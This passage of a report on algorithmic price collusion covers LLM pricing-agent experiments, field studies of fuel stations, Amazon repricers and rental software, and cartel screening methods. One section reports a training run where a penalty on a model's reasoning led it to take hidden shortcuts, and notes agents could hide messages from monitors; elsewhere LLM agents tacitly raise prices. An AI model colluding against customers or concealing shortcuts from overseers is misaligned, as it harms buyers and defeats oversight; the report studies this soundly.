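In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. The profit prompt again raised prices, but the effect was weaker. With the profit prompt, prices were above the Nash level in 16 of 21 runs and above the monopoly level in one. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash level.

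Garra then tested three interventions, with seven runs for each prompt. The first warned the agents in the prompt that the market was being monitored. The second subtracted an expected fine from each seller's profit. The fine grew with the seller's accumulated overcharge and with the chance of detection. The agents saw only the reduced profit and were not told about the fine. The third added another seller that charged random prices around 1.47.

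| Intervention | Average price, profit prompt | Price index, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Price index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 1.398 | −0.166 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.242 | 1.453 | −0.044 |
| Expected fine | 1.508 | 0.080 | 1.432 | −0.091 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.367 | 1.290 | −0.571 |

The warning more than halved the index for the profit prompt, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. The fine brought prices close to the Nash level. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but the resulting index isn't comparable with the others because an extra seller lowers the Nash price to about 1.38. Some of the drop also comes from ordinary competition rather than a breakdown of coordination. Seven runs are too few to measure any of these effects precisely.

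For the runs with fines, Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that the agents had noticed the scheme. Someone reading those plans would not have learned what was holding prices down.

The written plans otherwise resembled those in the original study. Agents given the profit prompt wrote 73.5% of the sentences about avoiding price wars, and agents given the undercutting prompt wrote 69.7% of those about starting one. However, Garra's agents followed their rivals' prices more closely with the undercutting prompt, where prices were lower, which is the reverse of what Fish and colleagues found. A monitor therefore can't assume that agents charge more when they respond more strongly to each other's prices.

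### More sellers and different models

Both sellers in these experiments used the same model, but real competitors may not. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to maximise profit over a long horizon charged 22% more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 10% when one of the two had a short horizon, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Against a Q-learning agent, the premium was 2% if that agent's policy was frozen and 8% if it kept learning. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left the premium almost unchanged at 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

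Adding sellers eventually lowered prices too. The increase was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Adding the third seller had raised prices, but Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between such agents is fragile when there are many of them or when they differ in patience, data or algorithm.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that prices depend heavily on which models the sellers use. Lee ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with their reasoning set to a minimum. The Nash price in these markets is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Four DeepSeek sellers charged 1.51 on average, 13% above the Nash price and close to the 11% in Keppo and colleagues' four-seller market. Four sellers using Anthropic's Claude charged 1.91, 43% above the Nash price. The drop that Keppo and colleagues found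 with four sellers may therefore be partly specific to DeepSeek's models.

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices either. The profit-based collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini (Google's model) sellers and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, the highest of any combination, while markets with one seller of each kind averaged 0.02. With 20 runs per combination, the overall pattern is more convincing than any single result.

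Lee attributes the high prices to where the models start and when they stop adjusting. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, and both models changed them very little afterward. During that later phase, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. The high prices lasted with little punishment for undercutting, and an impulse-response test might well have found no reaction.

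A competitor can profit from such an agent by charging less. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek earned more. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the profit prompt with one that had the undercutting prompt, the second charged less and earned more. The operator of the lower-priced agent would see in its own logs that the agent undercuts its rivals, and might reasonably conclude that it was competing hard, even though it would still be earning far more than it could at the Nash price.

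### Testing a prompt before using it

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which screens markets for algorithmic collusion, warns in *AI and collusion* (2026) that a traditional audit of an algorithm might not be enough for pricing tools built on language models. It advises businesses to consider "linguistic stress testing prompts" and adding explicit constraints against collusion.

The evidence on such constraints is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, and Garra's warning lowered prices, but not to the Nash level. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment where language-model firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee's summary, a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion in that experiment, but outside enforcement did. Operators who add a constraint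 would need to test it with their own model and prompt.

The CMA doesn't set out a procedure for stress testing, but the experiments suggest one. The operator could write several versions of its prompt that mean the same thing to a person, run each one many times in a simulated market with a known Nash price, and compare the resulting prices. This needn't be expensive, since Garra's entire set of experiments cost about $100. The results would depend on how realistic the simulated market was, and the operator would have to guess at demand to build it.

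Anyone testing a pricing agent would also have to choose its rivals, and that choice could change the result substantially. DeepSeek sellers scored 0.24 on the profit index when all four sellers used DeepSeek and 0.87 when two of the four used Gemini. An operator that tested its agent only against copies of that agent could approve it as nearly competitive and then see it charge much higher prices in the real market.

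An operator can also test its agent by rerunning past decisions. Everything the agent takes into account is in the text it receives, so an operator that has saved this text can change one item and ask for a price again. Fish and colleagues changed the plans, but an operator could instead change the rival's last price to see how its agent would have responded to a price cut. It would have to repeat each query because the model's output is partly random. It would also need the same version of the model, but it doesn't always control which version it gets. Lee collected data on two consecutive days and couldn't rule out that a provider had changed its model in between.

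Operators may have legal reasons to do this work. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that a company can't claim to have a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works.

### Whether the written reasoning is dependable

An operator with thousands of pages of plans would probably start by searching for suspicious words. Lee counted how often each model used certain terms in its plans and insights, and the results suggest that operators should not rely on such searches. The table compares these counts with prices in markets where all four sellers used the same model, though the counts also include mixed markets.

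| Model | Average price | Profit index | Texts with "collude" or "collusion" | Texts with "undercut" | Texts with "price war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.1% | 34% | 4% |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 23% | 14% | 26% |
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 34% | 68% | 53% |

DeepSeek agents wrote about collusion most often and had the lowest prices. Half of their runs settled near the Nash price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the agents described even that outcome as tacit collusion. GPT agents almost never used the word and had the highest average price, well above the monopoly level. A search for the word "collude" would therefore have flagged the market with the lowest prices but not the one with the highest. The GPT agents may not have been concealing collusion, since their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule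 to stay close to their rivals' prices, and prices drifted upwards.

The agents could also be wrong about their own situation. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00, where so few customers bought that each seller earned less than half its Nash profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Lee treats the plans as descriptions, not as evidence of why the agents chose their prices, citing earlier findings that a model's stated reasons may not match what produced its answer.

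Training can widen that gap. The clearest recent example comes from Google and does not involve pricing. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning in one training run. As a result, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

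Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not feed into any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, but anyone judging by the reasoning alone would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Even after the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts it took, so its reasoning remained useful for finding individual cases but had become misleading as a measure of how common they were.

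An operator could make the same mistake by training its pricing agent to stop writing about price wars or cooperation. The plans would look better, but prices might not change. The pricing experiments used models as their developers supplied them, so they don't show how likely this is. Agents that can message each other might also hide information in innocent-looking text, a possibility the CMA raises. An operator is more likely to keep the written reasoning informative if it leaves that reasoning out of the training targets, and it can check the reasoning against the prices the agent then charged.

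## Studies of real markets that use pricing software

Researchers studying a real market often don't know which sellers use pricing software, so they have to infer who adopted it. They also have to estimate what prices would have been without it. Most doubts about the field evidence concern one of these two steps.

### German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, so researchers can get a detailed price record for each station. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study pricing software that became widely available there in 2017. Vendors say the software learns from past prices, sales and costs, and that most customers let it run without human intervention. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as one supplier whose software German stations widely adopted. Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list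 of the stations that used such software.

They looked instead for abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain the method in a shorter article that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It uses four measures:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted when a competitor changed its price
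- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

The researchers used a statistical test to find the week with the sharpest break in each measure of a station's behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two of the four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition.

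Every series has a sharpest break somewhere, even if nothing important happened, so a few breaks are likely to coincide by chance. The timing is more convincing, because most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' promotional material suggests the software became widely available. But the method detects a change in behaviour whatever its cause, so a station that switched to simple automatic rules or got a more attentive manager could look much the same.

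Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their profits. For example, a station that expects business to improve might be more willing to pay for software, but its margin would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore estimated the effect using only the adoption explained by head office support for the software, which they inferred from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The approach would fail if head offices that supported the software also changed something else that affected margins.

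Margins rose only at stations that had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted the software, and they were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. A margin of 8 cents a litre, for instance, would become about 11 cents, which is a much smaller percentage increase in the price at the pump.

Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also help stations with no competitors and stations that are the only adopters in their markets. Other changes that a head office might make would probably affect stations with no competitors too. The size of the effect is less certain. In Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper, the effect was 9% on average and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted.

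In Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft, margins began to rise about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. That delay would fit programs that gradually learned to coordinate. With hourly pricing, a year would be far too short for the tabular Q-learning agents in most of the simulations to do so, but long enough for Frick's fastest agents. Managers might also have spent the year adjusting the software's settings or learning to trust it.

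In markets where every station had adopted, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but its response to price increases did not change. Part of this result follows from the method, because a faster reaction to competitors was one of the signs used to identify adopters. The method does not explain the difference between cuts and increases, which one would expect if stations were deterring each other from undercutting. However, a simple rule to match any price cut would produce the same behaviour.

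Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands. They also could not tell whether competing stations had bought the same program. They recommend that authorities take a census of the pricing software that stations use, which would help separate the effect of shared software from that of software in general.

### Swedish stations with known adoption dates

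Sweden's competition authority ordered fuel companies to disclose what software they used. Friberg (2024), in *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, analysed the answers together with prices from January 2021 to August 2023. Only eight stations in the four largest chains had ever used AI pricing, and all eight belonged to the same chain. Friberg knew when each one started, so did not need to infer adoption from behaviour.

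These stations changed their prices 33 times a month without AI and 286 times with it, and the median price increase fell from 29 öre to 1 öre. (There are 100 öre in a krona, and petrol cost roughly 20 kronor a litre.) This supports the idea that an abrupt change in a station's price record can reveal when it adopts learning software.

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) reports that margins at the AI stations were about 11 öre a litre lower than at other stations in the same chain. They were 14 öre lower when Friberg compared only the four stations that started using AI pricing in December 2022 with others in the same part of the country. Customers may have saved less than this suggests, because the AI stations charged relatively more during the afternoon peak and the margin figures don't give extra weight to the hours when stations sell the most.

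The Swedish and German results are compatible. Only one Swedish chain used AI, so its stations resembled the German stations that were the only adopters in their markets, and margins did not rise in those markets. Four of the eight stations also had less than nine months of data after they adopted.

Simpler software was much more common. Three of the four chains used outside vendors' rule-based programs, which follow instructions such as "stay five öre below the nearest competitor". Friberg compared 19 markets where two stations had no other competitor within a ten-minute drive.

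| The two stations' pricing | Price changes per month, average | Minutes to answer a price cut, median | Minutes to answer a price increase, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs from different vendors | 11.6 | 40 | 37 |
| Programs from the same vendor | 18.1 | 95 | 35 |
| One program, one person | 25.3 | 163 | 86 |

Prices changed less often in markets where both stations used rule-based programs than in markets where one station set prices by hand. A monitor that treated frequent price changes as a sign of software would therefore have found the eight AI stations but missed most of the automated ones. Stations responded faster to price cuts where both used programs, and fast responses could discourage undercutting. There is no sign that sharing a vendor made responses faster, but with so few markets, the characteristics of individual stations could explain much of the pattern.

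Some price changes at a station that uses AI pricing may not come from the AI. Friberg found two such stations, more than an hour's drive apart, that sometimes raised their prices sharply at the same time, and suggests that a person may have intervened.

### Repricing on Amazon

On Amazon, sellers of the same product share one page, and most buyers take the offer that Amazon features in the Buy Box. Price largely determines which offer that is. Many sellers use a repricer, a program that tracks competing offers and adjusts the seller's price by rules the seller chose.

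Chen, Mislove and Wilson's study of best-selling Amazon products showed how an outsider can use public data to find sellers that use pricing software. For four months, they recorded the offers of each product's top 20 sellers every 25 minutes. They looked for sellers whose prices closely followed a target, such as the lowest competing price or Amazon's own. This method works for software that reacts to competitors, but it would miss the kind that Wu and Zeevi studied, which uses only the seller's own prices and sales. It might also misclassify a person who diligently updates prices by hand as software.

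Musolff (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, had much better access because the data came from a repricing company, which knew when its clients switched the repricer on and which rules they chose. Sellers that started repricing cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Most of these sellers had told the program to undercut the cheapest competitor.

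If two sellers both do this, their prices fall until one reaches its minimum. Repricing companies therefore offer a second kind of rule that raises the price again once it has fallen far enough, in the hope that the competitor will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, this resetting rule eventually raised market prices by 11.4%.

Musolff's model shows why a seller would want to reset. Suppose one seller always undercuts by a small step k, and the other does the same but jumps back up to a price u whenever the price falls to l. The two take turns winning the customers on the way down. If π(p) is the profit from the whole market at price p, the resetting seller's average profit is

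V = 1 / (2(u − l + k)) × ∫ π(p) dp, from l to u

The k in the denominator is the time the seller loses during the reset, when the competitor makes all the sales. The best choice of l and u makes π the same at both ends of the cycle. If costs are zero, the market buys 20 − p units, and k is 1, then the seller does best by letting the price fall from about 14 to about 6. The average price during the fall equals the monopoly price of 10, and the two sellers together earn about 95% of the monopoly profit during that time.

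Neither program learns or punishes. The high prices also depend on the sellers choosing different rules. In the model, two undercutting sellers drive the price down to cost, and so do two resetting sellers if the steps are small. With two undercutting sellers and one that resets, the cycle cannot restart, because the undercutting sellers keep reacting to each other's low prices.

These estimates for markets with two to five competitive offers show that the increase took months to build up. They are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes this small.

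| Days since the seller switched on resetting | Seller's highest price | Competitors' highest price | Lowest price in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +12.5 | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| 30 | +14.5 | +0.4 | +2.8 |
| 60 | +16.7 | +3.4 | +4.0 |
| 90 | +18.1 | +7.8 | +8.0 |

The seller's price jumped at once, but its competitors took two or three months to follow. This makes the delay in Germany weaker evidence of learning, since a similar delay occurred here with rules that change only when a person changes them.

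Price cycles are easy to see on a chart, but Musolff needed a program to find them across hundreds of thousands of products. The program counted a cycle only if the price fell in at least seven steps between two peaks and at least four cycles came in a row. It missed some real cycles, for example when a delayed notification from Amazon caused a price to fall too far in one step. Because a seller cannot cycle alone, Musolff checked that the program was not just picking up noise by looking at how often two offers on a product cycled together. Exactly one offer appeared to be cycling 1.49% of the time, but when at least one was cycling, the chance that two were was 35%, far more than coincidence would produce.

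Cycling was still rare, even among products with at least one seller that used a repricer. Another common repricing rule, matching a competitor's price exactly, may be harder to detect. Two sellers that both use it could quickly settle at the monopoly price and stay there. Musolff notes that their stable prices would be hard to tell from competitive ones without reliable data on margins.

A monitor could learn how some pricing rules work from the descriptions that vendors publish, without seeing any code. One repricer, Informed, offers a "Smart Price Reset" that raises the price to its maximum during the hours with the fewest past sales, "in order to help drive prices up". Another, SellerSnap, has a "Yo-Yo" rule that can, for instance, raise the price to its maximum for 20 minutes in every three hours. These descriptions don't show which sellers use the rules.

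More recent research on online marketplaces has produced mixed results. For *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) repeatedly ran nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon and collected the results. They found that prices fall in categories where algorithmic pricing is widespread and shoppers consider few options, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Sellers on Amazon also bid for advertising, and when their programs learn to bid less, the savings can go into lower prices. Coordination between programs may therefore not lead to high prices.

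UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Kim of how Amazon responds when competing retailers raise their prices. Two weeks later, two-thirds of the increases that Amazon had matched were still in place, compared with about half of those it had not matched. Amazon's matching may have helped the increases last, or Amazon may have matched the ones that reflected higher costs and would have lasted anyway.

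In *Algorithms in the Wild*, Bramante used a custom-built repricer to run an experiment on an online marketplace. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the forced price changes that researchers use on simulated agents. The commercial repricers were less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones could behave in ways that looked collusive under some market conditions.

### Fast and slow sellers

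Prices can also rise because one seller's software is faster than another's. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied the prices of five online retailers of allergy medicines from April 2018 to October 2019. They could see each retailer's speed in its price record, so they didn't need to know what software it ran. According to Lee, they found that when only some sellers have faster pricing technology, prices rise for all of them.

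Suppose that in the standard simulated market, one seller sets its price first and cannot change it for a while, and a faster competitor then charges whatever earns it the most. If the slow seller charges the Nash price of 1.473, the fast one does too. But the slow seller knows that if it charges more, its competitor will also raise its price a little. The slow seller's best price is about 1.64, and the fast seller then charges about 1.55. The slow seller earns 0.237 and the fast one 0.295, compared with 0.223 each at the Nash price.

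Both prices are above the competitive level, although neither seller threatens the other or learns anything. The faster seller charges less and earns more, so it would look more competitive. Hartline and colleagues' audit would find no regret for the faster seller and regret of only about 0.017 for the slower one.

### Rental software that competitors share

Landlords who compete for the same tenants may all get their prices from one vendor. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) link common rental-pricing software to higher rents in US apartment buildings during economic recoveries. The software includes products from RealPage, which tenants have sued for allegedly helping landlords coordinate.

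Landlords with good forecasts could charge higher rents in a recovery without sharing anything, because they would notice rising demand sooner and raise rents faster. A downturn would be a better test for coordination, because landlords with good forecasts should also be quicker to cut rents, while coordinating landlords would have reason to keep them high.

Shared software could also harm tenants without raising the average rent. Friberg describes a model by Harrington in which a single vendor designs a pricing program to sell to competing firms. The program can't set higher prices on average, because a firm would then do better by refusing to buy it and undercutting a competitor that bought it. Instead, it makes prices respond more to changes in demand, which raises the firms' profits and leaves customers worse off. In this model, a monitor that compared average prices before and after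 adoption would miss the harm.

At the other extreme, two competitors could each send their costs to the vendor and automatically charge the monopoly price it sends back. Friberg compares this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a common partner instead of talking to each other. To tell these cases apart, a monitor would need to know what data the vendor collects from each client and how it uses them, and rents alone do not show this.

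### Whether high prices need learning

Musolff's sellers and the fast and slow retailers suggest that fixed rules are enough to raise prices, but in a real market nobody can rule out other causes. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory, where the researchers could see every rule.

Participants acted as sellers and used a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers. Each chose a starting price and set rules for what to do after winning or losing the Buy Box, such as keeping the same price, matching the competitor or undercutting it by a fixed amount. Two sellers' programs then competed for 50 periods, taking turns to change prices. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, costs were zero, and the cheaper seller made the one sale in each period, with ties settled at random. Participants played five games and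 could change their rules only between games.

The dashboard allows 67,068 distinct strategies, and the researchers calculated how each would do against every other. Any price from 2 to 10 can last as an equilibrium. Suppose both sellers charge 10 and each matches the other's last price. Each earns 5 per period on average. A seller that cuts its price to 9 earns 9 once, but its competitor matches the cut and both earn 4.5 per period from then on. The seller gains 4 at first and loses 0.5 in each later period, so the cut is profitable only if the game has fewer than eight periods left. The program can't time a cut for the end of the game, because its rules are the same in every period.

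Hillenbrand and colleagues then added features that real repricers offer, including a message that warned about price wars, advice from a language model and ready-made strategies. Most of these features raised prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard provided a rule that matched the competitor's price, and adding advice from a language model didn't raise them further. Average prices stayed roughly level within each game. The increases came mostly from higher starting prices and more cooperative rules that participants chose before their programs interacted.

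Prices can be high even when the software doesn't learn. People still thought somewhat strategically, and the dashboard's design influenced their choices. When language models filled in the dashboard instead, models that reason before answering reached substantially higher prices than people did, often by choosing rules that copied the competitor's last price. Models without reasoning more often chose to undercut the competitor, and their prices were low.

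Because learning isn't necessary for this, a monitor should not look only at the few firms that use learning agents. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe rule-based tools as far more common in online retail than learning ones, and Friberg found the same at Swedish petrol stations. But a fixed rule is much easier to inspect than a trained agent. An operator can read its own settings in a few minutes, and an investigator who obtained both sellers' settings could work out exactly how each would respond to a price cut.

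### What the researchers could not see

None of the field researchers had a learning agent's code, its objective or a record of how it had learned. Assad and colleagues could not check whether the objective of a German station's program was that station's profit or the profit of the whole chain, which may own several stations in the same area. Friberg knew when the AI started at each Swedish station, but the data don't show what objective it had been given. Musolff came closest, because a repricer's rule describes most of what it does. But Musolff had sales and cost data for only 4,035 offers. Prices on these offers fell by less than on the rest when the repricer came on, and their sales and profits also fell.

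The researchers also had hindsight. The test for breaks in Germany compares a station's behaviour before and after a given week, so it needs data from well after the change. A monitor who ran it in the summer of 2017 might have noticed within a month or two that many stations had started to set prices differently. Margins would not yet have moved, and an increase of a few cents a litre would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in fuel costs. On Amazon, a monitor who checked a market 30 days after a seller started resetting would have found prices only about 3% higher.

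What a monitor can detect also depends on the amount of data. Musolff had more than a billion price notifications from 19 months and could average across thousands of sellers. An authority with a complaint about one town or one product has a single case, in which a new competitor or a change in costs could easily hide an effect of 10%. The German result comes from comparing many local markets, so it cannot show that the stations in any particular market were coordinating.

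All of these comparisons also require data on sellers that don't use the software, or records from before sellers adopted it. Friberg could estimate the effect of AI on margins because most stations had not adopted it. A similar estimate was not possible for rule-based programs because they were already too common when the Swedish data began. To measure how learning agents affect prices in its own markets, an authority would have to start recording prices, costs and software use while many sellers still don't use such agents.

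## Statistical screening by competition authorities

Some competition authorities already collect prices in bulk, mostly to look for ordinary cartels. They run statistical tests called screens on this data to pick out markets for closer investigation, but screens don't prove collusion. Authorities rely on screens more now that fewer cartel members confess. Applications to leniency programmes, which reduce the penalty for a firm that reports its own cartel, fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020, according to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022). Learning agents could reduce applications further, because a firm can't report coordination it doesn't know about.

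Structural screens identify markets where collusion would be easy. Typical signs are few sellers, high barriers to entry, similar products, stable demand, visible prices and frequent interaction. Many online markets with pricing software have visible prices that change often, so those last two signs would not narrow the search much. The number of sellers is more useful, since Calvano and colleagues' agents coordinated less well in markets with three or four sellers than in markets with two. An authority that knew which sellers used learning software could narrow the search further.

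Behavioural screens look instead at what sellers did, usually at their prices or bids.

### Bids that are too close together

Most recent research on behavioural screens uses data from procurement, where firms bid for a public contract. In a rigged tender, the cartel decides beforehand who will win, and the other members submit higher "cover" bids so that the contest looks real. The cover bids often bunch together, a safe distance above the winning bid. Two simple statistics pick up this pattern. The coefficient of variation measures how spread out all the bids are:

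CV = standard deviation of the bids / average bid

The relative distance compares the gap between the two lowest bids with the spread of the losing bids:

RD = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids

These two invented tenders show how the statistics differ:

| | Bids, thousand euros | CV | RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive tender | 100, 104, 109, 115, 122 | 8.0% | 0.5 |
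| Rigged tender | 120, 126, 127, 128, 129 | 2.8% | 4.6 |

*On suspicious tracks* (2023) found that the coefficient of variation (CV) was highly predictive of cartels in railway construction. The Swiss competition authority used the CV and the relative distance (RD) to screen road-building tenders in the See-Gaster region. At first the results were inconclusive, perhaps because the cartel did not include every firm or every tender. The authority then selected the tenders with a low CV and a high RD and checked whether the same firms kept bidding in them, where the contracts were, and whether those firms took turns winning. It opened an investigation in 2013 and fined eight firms a total of about 5 million Swiss francs. According to the OECD, no earlier case had started from a statistical analysis of this kind.

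### Steady prices

Shops and petrol stations post prices instead of submitting bids, so the equivalent screen looks for prices that change unusually little over time. A human cartel has to renegotiate to change its price, which gives it a reason to leave prices alone. Pricing software can remove that reason by automatically adjusting the agreed price to market conditions, as Japan's competition authority pointed out in a 2021 study cited in the OECD's G7 note.

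For learning agents, the statistic can be badly misleading. These are its values for several price patterns in the standard simulated market, where the Nash price is 1.473:

| Each seller's price | Average price | CV over time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at the Nash price | 1.473 | 0% |
| Constant at 1.775 | 1.775 | 0% |
| Alternating between 1.66 and 1.89 | 1.775 | 6.5% |
| Picked at random from the 15 prices | 1.70 | 9.8% |

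As with Ye's rigid prices, the screen gives the same result for a pair pricing competitively and a pair pricing well above the competitive level. It would also fail to flag many agents that alternate between two high prices. When agents stop exploring, their prices vary less, whatever level they settle at, so a monitor might mistake this drop in variation for the start of a cartel.

Musolff's price cycles are an even harder case, because a cycle that averages the monopoly price can have a coefficient of variation of roughly 25%. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, treats as an open question when learning agents will collude and when their prices will cycle or become chaotic. Until researchers can answer it, a monitor can't infer much from steady or unstable prices alone.

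Price variation is more informative when combined with data on margins. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, used both to decide which of its many complaints about petrol cartels to pursue. For each city, it checked whether retail margins had risen over time, whether they were higher when stations' prices were closer together, and whether they had moved differently from margins in the rest of the state. It treated a city as suspicious only if all three were true, which allowed it to reject groundless complaints. A similar screen could distinguish a flat price of 1.775 from a flat price of 1.473 if cost data were available.

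### Sudden breaks and prices that ignore costs

A cartel's prices may jump when it forms and fall when it collapses. To look for such a jump, an analyst can fit an equation like this one to the price record:

price = a + b × cost + d × demand + g × D + error

The variable D is 0 before a candidate date and 1 from that date on. The analyst tries many dates and keeps the one that improves the fit most. If g, the coefficient on D, is large and positive at that date, prices rose by more than costs and demand can explain.

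When learning agents set prices, a break in the price data may not mark the start of coordination. A seller's prices can change abruptly when it adopts new software, even without coordination, and they may fall, as they did for the Amazon sellers who adopted a repricer. Any later coordination may develop too gradually to appear as a break, as the year-long delay at German petrol stations suggests. A monitor could test for a gradual price increase instead, but many other things could cause one over a year.

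Another screen looks for prices that have stopped following costs. This might work because, in the standard market, a rise in unit cost from 1.00 to 1.10 raises the Nash price by about 0.09 but the monopoly price by only about 0.03. Near the monopoly price, a further price increase drives more buyers out of the market, so the sellers absorb most of the extra cost. The gap between the two price rises depends on the demand formula and could disappear with some kinds of demand.

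The Q-learning agents in the standard market would fail this screen even if they were competing. Their only input is last period's prices, so a higher cost does not affect their prices until lower profits have gradually changed their estimates. With learning switched off, they would never react to the higher cost. The opposite error is also possible, because a petrol station's software could pass the screen by following every change in wholesale prices while keeping a wider margin.

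An operator could run the cost screen more easily than an authority, because it knows its own costs. The OECD reports that some companies already use screens to check their suppliers or as part of their own compliance programmes. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, uses structural screens to identify markets where its suppliers might form cartels. An operator checking its own agent would first want to know whether the agent receives cost data.

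### Prices that move together

Competitors may be colluding if their prices rise and fall together and neither costs nor demand explains it. Some screens test for a stable long-run relationship between two sellers' prices. Others predict each firm's bid from its costs and the features of the contract, then check whether the unexplained parts of different firms' bids are correlated. If the firms are competing, those parts should not be correlated, because each firm decides its bid alone.

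That reasoning suits sealed bids better than posted prices. A seller that can see its rival's price has good reason to react to it, even if it cares only about today's profit. In the standard market, if the rival raises its price from 1.473 to 1.64, the seller's best reply is to raise its own price by a little less than half as much. Two Amazon sellers competing fiercely by repeatedly undercutting each other also have highly correlated prices. Software makes these reactions faster, so a screen for fast parallel movement would mostly find sellers that use software.

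The OECD warns that correlated prices may come from illegal collusion, tacit collusion or coincidence. The correlation alone does not show whether the sellers communicated.

A more specific screen might look for punishment, but an episode may be too short to notice. Suppose prices change hourly and both sellers drop from 1.775 to 1.54, then climb back in equal steps over six hours. That day's average price would be only about 2% lower than usual, and an authority that records one price a day could miss the episode. In a settled market there may be no price cut to punish, and some agents hold high prices without punishing anyone.

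### Classifiers trained on known cartels

Because no single statistic works everywhere, researchers increasingly use machine learning to combine several. They calculate a set of statistics for each tender from past cases and label the tender as rigged or competitive. A program learns which combinations of values best predict the label, and can then estimate the probability that a new tender is rigged. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020), Wallimann, Imhof and Huber used this approach for cartels that compete against honest bidders. Their statistics measured the spread, skew and evenness of the bids.

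Classifiers are less accurate in markets that differ from those they were trained on. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) calculated the statistics for groups of firms instead of whole tenders, which halved the error rate in some cases. Typical values differed considerably between countries, but bid rigging changed them by similar proportions. The study suggests treating a halving of the median CV as a possible sign of collusion, a rule that would transfer between countries better than a fixed cutoff. To use this rule, an authority still needs to know the median CV in the same country when firms compete.

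Classifiers for learning agents have no comparable data to train on, because no authority or court has confirmed a case of autonomous collusion. The few algorithmic cases the OECD lists for the G7 countries mostly concern familiar offences, such as price fixing and the exchange of information through a shared intermediary. In one, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then used software to carry out the agreement. A classifier trained on such cases would learn to recognise collusion that people had agreed on.

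Simulations could provide as many examples as needed, but someone would have to label them, and Calvano and colleagues disagree with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso about whether such pairs are colluding. An authority that cared only about harm to customers could avoid this dispute by labelling pairs according to price. The classifier would still have to work in real markets, which differ from the simulated one far more than Swiss tenders differ from Japanese ones. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no clear standards exist for detecting algorithmic collusion in real markets.

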